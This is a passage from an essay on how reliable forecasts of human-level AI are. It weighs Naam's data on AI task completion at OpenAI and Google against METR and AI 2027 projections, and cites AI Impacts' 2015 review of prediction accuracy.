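Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports the second half of that remark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's trend or *AI 2027* suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either had projected. These findings seriously challenge forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks, though they may overstate the gap. As AI improves, employees probably give it harder and messier work, which would hold down its success rate even while its abilities grow. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable details, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's.

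Almost everyone underestimated AI revenue, which is evidence on the other side because customers pay for work they find useful. But as Todd notes, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Both results are compatible with human-level AI arriving in either 2028 or 2050.

Forecasting a date decades ahead is also a different skill from forecasting next year's test scores. People get better at the second by making many forecasts and seeing the results, but the first human-level AI can arrive only once. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) observes that the predicted dates differ by as much as a century, so many individual forecasters must be wrong by decades, whatever their motives. It also lists the similarity between old and new predictions as weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding to what they learned.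 That reason for distrust has weakened since 2022, because published researchers have moved their date for HLMI eighteen years closer. They have clearly responded to something, but we won't know whether they responded correctly until human-level AI arrives or many more years pass without it.
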